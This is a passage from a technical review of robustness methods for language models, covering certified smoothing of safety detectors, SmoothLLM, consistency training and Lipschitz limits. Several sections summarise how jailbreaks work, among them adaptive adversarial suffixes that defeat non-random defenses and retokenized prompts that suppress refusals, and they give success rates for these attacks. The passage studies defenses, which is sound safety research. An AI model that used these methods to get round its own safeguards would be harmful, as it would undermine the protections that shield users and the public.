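| Words deleted | Words left on average | Replacements covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 2 |
| 90% | 20 | 5 |
| 95% | 10 | 11 |
| 99% | 2 | 59 |

In practice the share falls as more words are deleted, and no classifier could achieve the result in the last row on a task that requires reading the text. The loss of accuracy depends on the task. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with at least 90% of the words deleted. It still identified spam with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 98.0% on full texts. When it rated Yelp reviews from one to five stars, accuracy dropped from 69% to 57%. Deletion does less harm on spam because spam contains many telltale words, while a star rating can depend on a single "not"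 or "very".

The vote share is an estimate from a limited number of copies. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 copies per text and replaced the observed share with a cautious lower bound, so their certificates hold with 95% confidence.

### Certified radii for safety detectors

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied randomized smoothing to safety detectors, language models prompted to label a request as safe or unsafe. They altered each token with a probability of 10%, either masking it or replacing it with a random token. A second model tried to repair the text before it went to the detector. Masking gives the same bound as deletion, and random replacement gives almost the same one when the vocabulary is large. Both certificates cover only token replacements, not insertions or deletions.

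The table shows the average certified radius, in tokens, over 50 short harmful requests.

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

A radius much larger than two tokens would make little sense for these requests. Chen and colleagues estimated how many key tokens someone would have to remove from each request before it was no longer harmful. A detector should tolerate at most one fewer removal than that, and this limit averaged 2.12 tokens.

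These radii depend on an extremely low threshold for flagging a request. Because the noise leaves 90% of the tokens intact, one edit could in the worst case change the result for 90% of the copies. Even if the detector flagged every copy of the original request, the bound would guarantee only that 10% would still be flagged after one edit, far short of a majority. Chen and colleagues therefore flag a request if more than 0.0046% of its copies look unsafe, or about one in 22,000. With a threshold of 10% or 50%, they found that the average radius was zero.

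With the low threshold, a radius of r requires the detector to flag at least

1 − 0.1ʳ + 0.000046

of the copies of the original request. That is about 90% for one edit, 99% for two and 99.9% for three. Estimating such shares precisely takes many samples. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request, and all their certificates together took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

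A threshold of one in 22,000 could also cause false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose it using ordinary chat prompts. The detector never flagged a noisy copy of these prompts in 100,000 tries per prompt. But they checked the threshold on the same prompts they used to set it, so the result is weak evidence about other harmless prompts. For example, a lawyer's question about a crime seems much more likely than a request for a recipe to have at least one flagged copy in 22,000.

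### Suffixes and the limits of testing

For attacks that add a suffix, Chen and colleagues instead left the first ten tokens of the request untouched, added padding at the end, and altered each token after the tenth with a probability of 25%. The average certified radius for the Llama 3 detector rose to 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. These radii are numbers of replacements within the altered region, so they don't mean that the detector withstands any suffix of six tokens.

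The average radii also reflect the settings as much as the detector. With masking, the guaranteed share after r edits can't exceed 0.25ʳ, which drops below the threshold at r = 8, so no detector could have scored more than seven. Altering half of the tokens raised the averages to 11.47 and 12.35. Altering all of them made the radius infinite, because the detector then uses only the first ten tokens and later edits can't affect its output.

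Certificates give a lower limit on robustness, while successful attacks give an upper limit. Chen and colleagues also tested four defenses that involve no randomness, among them a filter for improbable text and a reminder to behave safely. When the attacker could take the defense into account, the models refused none of the 50 harmful requests in 11 of 12 combinations of defense and model, and 2% in the other. When the attacker prepared the same kind of suffix without access to the defense, the models refused 70% to 100%. A high refusal rate in a test of the second kind is therefore poor evidence about the worst case. (A program counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so some of the other replies may have been harmless.)

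Three randomized defenses still refused 62% to 88% of the requests under the stronger test. Chen and colleagues don't take these rates as evidence of real robustness. The randomness makes it hard for an attacker to find suffixes that work, but such suffixes may still exist. For these defenses, the certified radius is a more reliable measure of robustness, even though it is small.

Chen and colleagues prove that their bound is the best possible given only the share of flagged copies. A larger certified radius would require either a different kind of noise or more information about the detector, such as a limit on its Lipschitz constant.

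### Certifying more edits

One way to change the noise is to adapt it to the length of the text. A fixed deletion rate of 90% leaves 10 words of a 100-word message and 100 words of a 1,000-word message, though 20 or 30 might be enough to classify either. AdaptDel, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, sets the deletion rate for a text of n words to

max(p₀, 1 − k/n)

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is the number of words to keep on average in long texts. With p₀ = 0.9 and k = 23, a 230-word review loses 90% of its words and a 920-word review loses 97.5%. The proof becomes harder, because inserting or removing a word now changes the deletion rate as well. A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best k in each.

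The table compares both with CERT-ED, an earlier method with a fixed rate of 90%. Each cell gives the average certified radius in words, followed by the accuracy.

| Task | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 0.75 / 58.6% | 0.99 / 57.0% | 0.77 / 56.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.35 / 88.3% | 2.86 / 88.0% | 2.77 / 88.1% |
| Spam | 5.03 / 97.8% | 6.25 / 97.7% | 12.35 / 96.9% |
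| Unreliable news | 4.94 / 98.2% | 5.65 / 97.9% | 10.69 / 95.1% |

AdaptDel increased the radius by 14% to 32% with little loss of accuracy. AdaptDel+ more than doubled it for spam and unreliable news but did no better than AdaptDel on the other two tasks. Some of its gain probably comes from deleting more words rather than from matching the deletion rate to the length. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum rate to 95%, its radius for spam rose to 11.58, nearly as large as that of AdaptDel+, and its accuracy was 97.7%, higher than that of AdaptDel+.

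Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to four or five more edits, since each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million. AdaptDel and CERT-ED performed about equally well against existing attack programs, so the larger radii made no clear difference there.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the noisy copies readable. A language model first selects the most important words of a text. The method then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms, compares the meanings of the resulting copies, and counts only the votes of the largest group of similar ones. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for GSM8K math problems. SelfDenoise, an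 earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words, reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92.

These radii are less secure than the ones from deletion. Wang and colleagues multiply the largest possible loss of votes by a factor γ, the chance that a visible edit changes the classifier's answer. They set γ equal to the vote share by assuming that the classifier's answer is independent of whether the edited words are visible, but they don't prove a limit on it. The effect is small for a confident classifier with two labels. At a vote share of 95%, the edits may affect 47% of the copies instead of 45% before the certificate fails.

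The proof requires that the copy contain no information about a hidden word, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. The radius also applies to the shortened text, but an edit to the full text could change which words the language model selects. The results are therefore better seen as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

### Cutting the cost of the vote

Thousands of copies per input are too many for most services. Looking up synonyms in a dictionary takes less compute than generating words with a language model. Wang and colleagues report that their method is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, but it still needs 1,000 copies of each text.

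The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single run of the model. The proxy adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run the full certificate on a few hundred inputs and check how often the proxy would approve one that the full certificate does not. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, so in tests on images the total fell from 2,000 runs per input to 51.

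In return, the guarantee becomes weaker. It limits how often, on average over future inputs, the proxy approves a prediction that an attacker has flipped, but it no longer covers each input separately. Zargarbashi and colleagues set this limit at 5% and tested the method on news topics, with an attacker who may insert tokens. The middle columns show the share of texts that each method certified.

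| Inserted tokens | Full certificate | Proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

False approvals stayed below 5% of all texts, as guaranteed, but they can be a large share of the approvals. They made up about 6% of approvals for one insertion (4.5 out of 70.7) and nearly three quarters for five. The danger is probably smaller than these shares suggest, because the method treats every text the full certificate can't cover as one an attacker could flip. Still, users have little reason to trust an approval for five insertions.

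The guarantee also assumes that the original inputs, before any tampering, resemble the examples used to set the threshold, so an attacker may alter a text but not choose what kind of text to send. This assumption is reasonable for auditing a large collection of documents, one of the uses that Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest, but it fits a safety detector poorly because people who want harmful answers choose their own requests. They could concentrate on a topic where the proxy makes many mistakes, and the guarantee, which averages over all topics, would no longer hold for their requests. A safer option is to run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. This certifies about as many inputs as the full certificate alone, but it still took 829 runs per input in the image tests, and the guarantee is still an average.

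### SmoothLLM and the fragility of attacks

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, also votes over noisy copies, but it protects the model that answers the request, not a separate detector. It randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each of N copies of a prompt and has the model answer all of them. A classifier then labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns an answer with the majority label.

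SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the adversarial suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. The guarantee then depends on how often random edits change that many. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the example of a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character suffix. If SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of the prompt, an average of 10 fall in the suffix, and the chance that at least 6 do is 97.8%. For k = 6, each randomly edited copy of the prompt would therefore have at least a 97.8% chance of resisting the attack, and a majority vote over ten copies would almost never fail.

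Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that attacks don't stop working at any particular number of changes. For scattered changes in Llama 2, the success rate after k changes roughly followed the curve

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The fitted curve gives a success rate of 4.4% for six changes and never falls below 1.3%. When the changed characters were adjacent, the fitted minimum was 4.3%. These minimums are extrapolated, but the measured success rates also declined gradually instead of dropping to zero.

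They therefore propose a weaker assumption. A suffix is "(k, ε)-unstable" if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with a probability of at most ε. Each copy then resists the attack with a probability of at least

α = (1 − ε) · P(at least k characters of the suffix change)

and the chance that at least half of the N copies resist is

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

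where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a guarantee of 95%. By their own formula, three copies already give 98.6%, and ten give more than 99.99%.

The formula behind such high numbers requires that every suffix fail in at least 95% of its altered versions. But the 5% success rate is an average over many suffixes, so it could also mean that one suffix in twenty survives nearly every change while the others always fail. Voting would then give no protection against the durable suffixes, however many copies SmoothLLM made, and an attacker would look for those. Measuring ε separately for each suffix would show which case applies.

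Even then, the guarantee would cover only attacks like the ones measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that attacks written in natural language tolerate more changes than meaningless suffixes do, and they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. Chen and colleagues' certificates don't need that assumption. Chen and colleagues also certified their detectors under random character changes. Those certificates cover every possible character replacement within a certain radius, but the radius averaged only 2.3 to 3.8 characters.

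The noise also affects harmless prompts. Changing 10% of the characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, typos in a smaller share of words nearly halved the accuracy of small models.

### Edits and answers that remain uncovered

None of these certificates covers a paraphrase that exceeds the permitted number of edits. Rewording "The doctor did not approve the drug" as "The physician withheld approval of the medicine" replaces five of the seven words, so a certificate for two tokens does not cover the new sentence.

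Robustness within the radius is also a problem when an edit should change the answer. A classifier with a certified radius of one word must give the same answer for "The doctor has approved the drug" and "The doctor has not approved the drug", so it is wrong about one of them. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem with safety detectors. When GPT-4o repaired the masked requests, the average certified radius rose to 2.76, but the requests could undergo only 2.12 edits on average before losing their harmful meaning. GPT-4o seems to have reconstructed harmful requests from the context even after the key words were gone. Adding a suffix such as "Do not answer this" to a dangerous question also arguably makes it harmless.

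Certifying long answers is also infeasible. A vote needs a small set of outcomes, such as "safe" and "unsafe", but a model may write a different text for every copy of a prompt. One could certify each token in turn, but a 500-token answer would then take 500 votes, or two million runs at 4,000 copies per vote. The answer's radius would be the smallest of the 500, which is zero if two tokens are nearly tied at any step.

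Chen and colleagues describe another option, in which a judge labels each complete answer as safe or unsafe and the certificate guarantees a minimum share of safe answers. But with 25% of the tokens masked, even a model whose answers were all safe would have a guaranteed share of only 0.25², or about 6%, after two edits. A low guaranteed share can be enough for a detector, because a few flagged copies can trigger a refusal. A 6% guarantee is useless for the answers themselves, because up to about 94% of them could still be unsafe.

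## Training models to ignore harmless edits and respond to meaningful ones

A model that gives the same answer to every prompt is perfectly smooth. Its Lipschitz constant is zero and no edit ever flips it, but it is useless. Changing "maximum" to "minimum", kilograms to pounds or "approved" to "not approved" should usually change the answer. A better goal than smoothness is a large value of

share of meaning-changing edits that change the answer − share of meaning-preserving edits that do

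The constant model scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that guesses at random also scores about 0, because it changes its answer equally often after both kinds of edit. A high score doesn't prove that the new answers are right, so testers also need to check the answers to the edited prompts.

### Reusing the old solution after the task has changed

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They edited each problem up to ten times in a row in one of three ways: deleting a tenth of the remaining text, replacing a common word with obscure jargon, or swapping one pivotal word, such as "max" for "min". They then ran the models' programs on the original problem's tests, so a pass means the program still solves the original task.

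| Edit | Passed the old tests | Passed, with the function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Pivotal word swapped | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models often ignore changes in meaning as readily as they ignore noise. Part of the cause is the function name in the starter code, which usually describes the original task. Replacing it with a neutral name reduced reuse of the old solution by 10 to 20 percentage points. But a name that still describes the old task contradicts the edited text, so a model that follows the name isn't clearly wrong.

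The pass rates also don't measure how often the models were wrong, because a program that passes the old tests can still be a reasonable answer to the edited problem. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, defined as unbroken runs of "non-space characters". The edits replaced "characters" with "glyphs" and later "phonemes", and the models kept splitting the text at spaces, which still seems the most sensible solution. A program that fails the old tests may just have a fault unrelated to the edit, since 8% to 15% of programs were faulty before any edit. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that tests written for the edited problems would give clearer results.

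Reasoning didn't help. Reasoning models reused the old solution 4 points more often than non-reasoning models after jargon edits, and the two groups didn't differ significantly after word swaps. The explanations changed more than the programs. More than half of the explanations that differed noticeably from the original came with a program that still passed the old tests, so an explanation that mentions an edit is weak evidence that the model has acted on it.

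A meaningful edit can also leave a question with no answer. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 school math problems into 4,473 variants, some with the same answer and some unanswerable. The strongest of the four models, o4-mini, solved 98% of the originals and scored 0.97 to 0.99 on paraphrases, typos and format changes. For unanswerable questions, a judge model scored replies from 0 (a confident answer) to 1 (an explicit objection). All four models averaged at least 0.92 when essential information was missing. When the question had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini averaged only 0.07 to 0.08.

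The small model phi4-mini, the weakest on the original problems, averaged 0.47 on impossible premises. A model's stability under harmless edits is therefore poor evidence that it will notice a meaningful one. The prompts asked for a final number in a fixed format, which may have discouraged objections, but models given the same format still objected when information was missing.

### Penalizing differences between equivalent prompts

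Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to prompts that developers consider equivalent. *Position* (2026) writes the goal as

f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x

where g is an edit that should make no difference. A typical loss, which training tries to minimize, has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · average of JS(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all pairs of wordings

The cross-entropy is low when the model gives the correct answers a high probability. The second term compares the output distributions pᵢ and pⱼ for two wordings of the same question, and λ sets its weight. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

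JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2

KL(p‖m) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v)/m(v)), over all tokens v

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Without the cross-entropy, the constant model would be a perfect solution.

This loss penalizes differences in probability, whether or not the answer flips. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 90% on one wording and 60% on another. Greedy decoding gives "yes" both times, but the divergence is 0.063. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.0002. Training on this loss therefore only weakly discourages flips when "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely.

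The loss also cannot determine which edits preserve meaning. If a developer pairs a question about the maximum with one about the minimum as equivalent, the consistency term trains the model to ignore the difference.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired clean prompts with "wrapped" versions that added a user's mistaken opinion or a jailbreak. In one method, the model answers the clean prompt and then learns to give that answer to the wrapped one. The other method instead makes the activations match, with the loss

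average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and the final tokens that both prompts share, where h₀ comes from the model before training. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to attention weights and MLP activations, with competitive results.

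Choosing which prompts to pair is partly a policy decision. Irpan and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to help build a bomb but will write realistic fiction about building one. A developer who pairs the two requests has decided that the fictional framing shouldn't change the model's response. The method also relies on the clean answer being good, since it would train the model to repeat a wrong answer just as it would a right one. *Position* cites an experiment in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models that researchers had built to study such flaws.

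### The same text in different tokens

Retokenized versions of a text are certain to be equivalent, because only the division into tokens changes. Wolf and colleagues found that splitting a single token usually had little effect. When they split up to 20 tokens per sentence, the target continuation became less likely in all 16 sentences, but at very different rates. Each further split tended to have a larger effect than the last in nine sentences and a smaller one in four.

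Retokenization can also undo a refusal. OLMo-2-7B gave no unsafe replies to 200 harmful requests with standard tokenization. Random retokenizations that added 21 to 40 tokens led to unsafe replies in 23% of attempts, and the most damaging ones from an automated search did so for 40% of the requests. These rates are probably too high, since a manual check confirmed harmful compliance in only 39 of 56 replies that the judge model had labeled unsafe. An attacker also has to submit tokens directly, which most chat services don't allow.

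To see what had changed inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained one linear probe to recognize harmful prompts, as a measure of the refusal signal, and another to recognize their topic.

| Tokens | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 76% |
| Random | 60% | 57% |
| Found by search | 32% | 59% |

The search weakened the refusal signal far more than random retokenization did, but this was not true of the information about the topic. Adding the refusal direction back made the model refuse 79% of the requests it had answered unsafely, while adding a random direction of the same length had no such effect. This is good evidence that the refusal mechanism still worked but had not been triggered.

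For consistency training, a frozen copy of the model reads the standard tokens and the copy in training reads a retokenized prompt t. The loss adds up their differences over the tokens of an answer y that the frozen copy wrote:

d(t) = Σ KL(frozen copy's next-token distribution ‖ trained copy's next-token distribution)

Wolf and colleagues sampled eight retokenizations of each prompt and trained on the two with the largest loss, along with the standard version. They prove that retokenizing only the prompt leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged. Retokenizing the answers as well raises that minimum and teaches the model to write in unusual tokens.

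Training reduced unsafe replies under the search from 40% to 2%. It also protected against random typos, although the training had not included them. Changing eight characters in each harmful request raised the original model's unsafe replies from 0% to 19.5%, but the trained models stayed at or below 1%.

Protection against adversarial suffixes was uneven. The table comes from a separate set of runs and compares matching outputs with matching activations at the last prompt token. The last two columns show accuracy changes in percentage points.

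| Model and method | Unsafe, retokenized | Unsafe, with suffix | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, outputs | 40.0% → 2.8% | 65.5% → 81.6% | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, activations | 40.0% → 3.2% | 65.5% → 45.5% | −4.2 | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, outputs | 32.0% → 0.5% | 41.0% → 22.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, activations | 32.0% → 1.5% | 41.0% → 17.0% | −29.3 | −2.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, outputs | 38.5% → 9.5% | 46.5% → 73.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 |
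| Gemma-3-4B, activations | 38.5% → 4.0% | 46.5% → 24.5% | −9.5 | −54.1 |

Matching outputs made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to suffixes. Matching activations made all three models less vulnerable, but Llama lost 29 points on MMLU and Gemma lost most of its ability to solve GSM8K problems. Gemma's improvement is also doubtful because 41% of its replies to prompts with suffixes were degenerate text, such as a single repeated token. Wolf and colleagues don't count such text as unsafe, but it doesn't show that the model learned to refuse.

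The training data also had to include harmful prompts. When it contained only harmless ones, the search still succeeded for 31.5% of requests, even though training had removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for the two tokenizations of harmful prompts. So bringing activations closer together is not enough to make refusals stable. Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed in OLMo, but in Llama they rose from 6% to 19% when training matched the outputs.

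### Resolving conflicts between wordings

Developers can also train a model on many wordings of each question without any consistency term. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that the wordings then pull the model in conflicting directions. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients reduced their length by about a fifth.

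Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, merges the wordings' gradients in three steps. It discards the smallest 20% of entries in each gradient, chooses the sign with the larger total for each parameter, and averages only the entries with that sign. If three wordings give a parameter gradients of 3, 2 and −4, the ordinary average is 0.33. Prompt-TIES chooses the positive sign, because 3 + 2 exceeds 4, and returns 2.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random instead.

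Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task. The main measure was how much the score for the same question varied between wordings. This measure excluded questions that a model never answered well, because consistent failure would otherwise count as robustness. In the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, both merging methods roughly halved this variance with little loss of accuracy. The benefit disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters.

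Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. But both large models used LoRA and neither small one did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. The large models also varied less to begin with, so they had less room to improve.

The consistency loss with the Jensen–Shannon term gave erratic results. It was the best method on every measure for Llama 3.1 8B but produced the highest variance of any method in both Qwen models. In the Llama models, it brought the output distributions for different wordings closer together on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. Sadrieh tuned the weight λ on only one model, so better tuning might help.

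Even with these methods, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In a sample of six difficult questions, a model trained with Prompt-TIES answered four the same way under every wording, but its answer to one of those four was wrong. Sadrieh varied only the wording, so the results don't show whether the trained models still respond to edits that change the correct answer.

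### Training under a Lipschitz limit

Consistency training acts on chosen pairs of prompts, whereas a Lipschitz limit restricts how fast the output can change everywhere. Luo and colleagues describe LipsFormer, an earlier design that replaces parts of the transformer with versions that have a finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues point out that it doesn't constrain the weights during training. They do so themselves by limiting each matrix's largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. One of their methods approximates

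σ → min(σ, σ_max)

for all singular values σ after every training step. They also modified attention and the residual connections and removed layer normalization.

A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of the next tokens in Shakespeare's text correctly. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21%, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required loosening the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

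The loss of 18 points may overstate how much smoothness reduces performance, since the constrained model's true Lipschitz constant could be well below 10. A more precise calculation of the constant might allow larger weights under the same limit. In small image classifiers, Newhouse and colleagues reduced the bound from 7,619 to 15 with no loss of accuracy on clean images, and the constrained network withstood adversarial changes better. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz constraint helped language models learn "impossible languages".

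A model still needs some steepness to respond to meaningful edits. Suppose replacing "max" with "min" should move the logit gap between two answers from 4 to −4. If the logits have Lipschitz constant L and the two prompts' embeddings are a distance D apart, the gap can change by at most √2·L·D. With L = 2, the embeddings would have to be at least 2.8 apart.

A uniform Lipschitz limit also applies the same way to typos and changes in meaning. It allows the output to change more when prompts are farther apart, and Liu and Chu found that typos moved a model's internal vectors farther than synonyms did. Swapping "max" for "min" probably moves them about as far as a synonym would, since it leaves the other tokens intact. If the embeddings follow the same pattern, the limit allows the answer to change more after a typo than after a swap that reverses the task.
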